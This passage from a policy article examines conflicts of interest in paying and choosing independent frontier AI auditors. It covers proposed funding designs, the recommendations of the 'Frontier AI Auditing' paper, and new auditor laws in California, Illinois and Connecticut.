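Refusing fees does not remove personal ties either. Curi (2026) reported in *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* that one of the lead outside investigators of the Hugging Face incident is married to Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who joined the board of OpenAI's nonprofit foundation. A METR spokesperson said Christiano joined after the investigation ended. Some White House officials and AI executives told Axios that the existing testing groups are too close to the leading companies.

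Testing by government staff removes the outside evaluator and its clients from the government's decision, but it works only if the government can hire enough people. Brundage and colleagues noted that UK AISI reported more than 100 technical staff and £66 million in annual funding, while the American center had substantially fewer resources. Government testers can have conflicts too. They may hope for a job at a developer, or their agency may want to promote the country's AI industry or defend a model it has already bought. Subpart 9.5 doesn't cover government employees, so ordinary government ethics rules would have to address these conflicts.

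Brundage and colleagues consider insurers promising as well. An insurer that will pay for a developer's accidents wants to know the real risk, so it has a reason to hire an accurate auditor. But an insurer whose policy covers up to $1 billion of damage has no direct financial reason to care whether a disaster costs $2 billion or $200 billion. Koivula and Tlaie argue that because AI risks can be global and systemic, insurance would work only with clear liability laws.

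Elon Musk has suggested that American and Chinese developers review each other's models. They have the skill, but each reviewer would be a competitor with a motive to exaggerate problems and an interest in learning the other's secrets.

### What *Frontier AI Auditing* recommends

Brundage and colleagues don't choose among these payment models because they found little evidence about which would work best for AI. But they think the present arrangement is risky enough to change before the field grows much larger, and they called for progress on alternatives by the end of 2026. By early December, developers were still choosing their own evaluators in the best-known new programs. OpenAI had selected four assessors, and Anthropic was paying Accenture.

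For auditors that developers still pay, the paper recommends several limits:

- Payment should not depend on the findings, and an audit firm should keep its audits strictly separate from consulting.
- Lead auditors should hold no direct shares in the company they audit. Other team members should disclose any they hold.
- People who move between developers and auditors, in either direction, should wait for a cooling-off period.
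- Standard contract terms should make it harder for developers to shop for a favorable auditor.
- A firm should avoid depending on any one client for a material part of its revenue.

Other fields often treat 10 or 15 percent of a firm's annual fees as material. Brundage and colleagues suspect that AI auditing may need a higher threshold because there are so few frontier developers. The invented evaluator would exceed either threshold, since A pays 37.5 percent of its fees once grants are excluded. B, which looked like a minor client, pays 12.5 percent, which is between the two thresholds. The government pays half, so a rule written to protect auditors from developers would also limit the evaluator's reliance on public contracts.

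The paper allows some flexibility because experts are scarce. For example, someone who recently left a developer could work as a subcontractor on a narrow technical part of an audit but could not lead the audit. The paper also proposes a body to oversee auditors, similar to the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which Congress created after the Enron scandal to supervise the auditors of public companies. The new body could inspect auditors' work and revoke their accreditation. Many of the paper's authors work for evaluators, including METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and AVERI, which could gain business if auditing became standard. These evaluators would also have to follow the stricter rules the paper proposes.

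### State laws on AI verifiers

California has gone furthest toward licensing evaluators. On September 9, 2026, Governor Gavin Newsom signed two laws on the subject. One of them, SB 813, creates a voluntary system of independent verification organizations under the state's Government Operations Agency, starting January 1, 2027. According to Sen. Jerry McNerney's office, these organizations must have suitable expertise, use credible methods and "remain independent from the entities they assess".

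The second law, AB 1405, sets standards for AI auditors' independence, transparency and integrity, according to StateScoop's *Newsom signs legislation establishing framework for third party AI auditors* (2026). The state must set up a registry of auditors by January 1, 2029. From that date, only registered auditors may carry out the audits the law covers, according to Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026). The law covers assessments needed to comply with state law, so the ban apparently would not apply to a test that a developer commissions only for its own information. OpenAI supported both bills. The Business Software Alliance, a trade group, opposed them because it feared California would create a separate system while national and international standards were still developing.

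A registry lets the state bar auditors from the work by revoking their registration, a penalty that voluntary standards lack. But registration alone doesn't change who pays the auditor. In Gujarat, 29 percent of the readings were false even though the auditors were certified.

Illinois's Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, signed in July 2026, requires major frontier developers to undergo an independent audit every year, according to StateScoop. A developer under such a law can't avoid criticism by skipping the audit, but if it can still choose its auditor, it has the same reason as a factory in Gujarat to look for a lenient one.

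Connecticut is trying a smaller scheme. Its AI law was enacted on May 27, 2026, according to Hunton's *Connecticut Signs Comprehensive AI Bill into Law* (2026). The Connecticut General Assembly's bill analysis (2026) describes a pilot in which the state may approve up to five organizations to verify compliance with its AI and privacy laws. Five would be enough to compare different ways of paying and assigning verifiers, if the state chose to do so.

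### Control over access

None of these payment changes would by itself stop a developer from withholding access, which Brundage and colleagues also see as a source of pressure on evaluators. Even if a neutral fund paid the evaluator, the developer could still disable its accounts, ignore its questions or give it the new model only two days before release.

Random assignment helps a little. If the hypothetical evaluator were one of five chosen at random, it would have only a one-in-five chance of evaluating A's next model, so a grudge on A's part would matter less to it. But its other research might still depend on A's goodwill. A stronger remedy would be to make developers give every assigned evaluator the same access, on terms fixed before anyone knows which evaluator will do the work. A clearinghouse or fund could make this a condition of membership, but developers could refuse to join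 a voluntary scheme, so only a law could make the condition reliable.

### The invented evaluator under each design

The table assumes that the evaluator keeps its total income at $12 million wherever it can.

| Design | Where its income comes from | Who chooses the evaluator | Conflict removed | Conflict that remains |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Present arrangement | A 25%, B about 8%, government 33%, grants 33% | Developers and the government, separately | None | Fear of losing A or B; stronger leniency toward A |
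| Federal clearinghouse | Clearinghouse 33%, government 33%, grants 33% | Clearinghouse | Direct dependence on A and B | Pressure through the clearinghouse; reliance on federal bodies for two-thirds of income |
| Pooled private fund | Fund 33%, government 33%, grants 33% | Fund | Direct dependence on A and B | Developers' influence over the fund; control over access |
| Donations only | Donors 67%, government 33% | Developers for their own tests; the government for its tests | Fees from A and B | Donors' holdings; control over access |
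| Government staff | A 37.5%, B 12.5%, grants 50%, from a total of $8 million | Nobody; officials do the government's tests | Its influence on the government's findings | Greater dependence on A in its private work |

Without the government contract, the evaluator would depend more on A. That wouldn't matter to CAISSI as long as its own staff did all the testing, but it would if CAISSI ran short of staff and asked the evaluator for help.

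None of the designs settles who writes the tests. If the evaluator helped a clearinghouse draft its accreditation standards or a common test protocol, the evaluator could favor its own methods and make qualifying harder for competitors. The clearinghouse would need a rule like section 9.505-2 of the Federal Acquisition Regulation to keep authors from profiting directly from what they wrote.

Rotation could also make unequal access to information worse. One evaluator may now know the secrets of both A and B. If five evaluators took turns, each spending two years with each company, all five would know both companies' secrets after ten years. Each would need separate confidentiality agreements with A and B, and the clearinghouse or fund would have to check that all five kept them.
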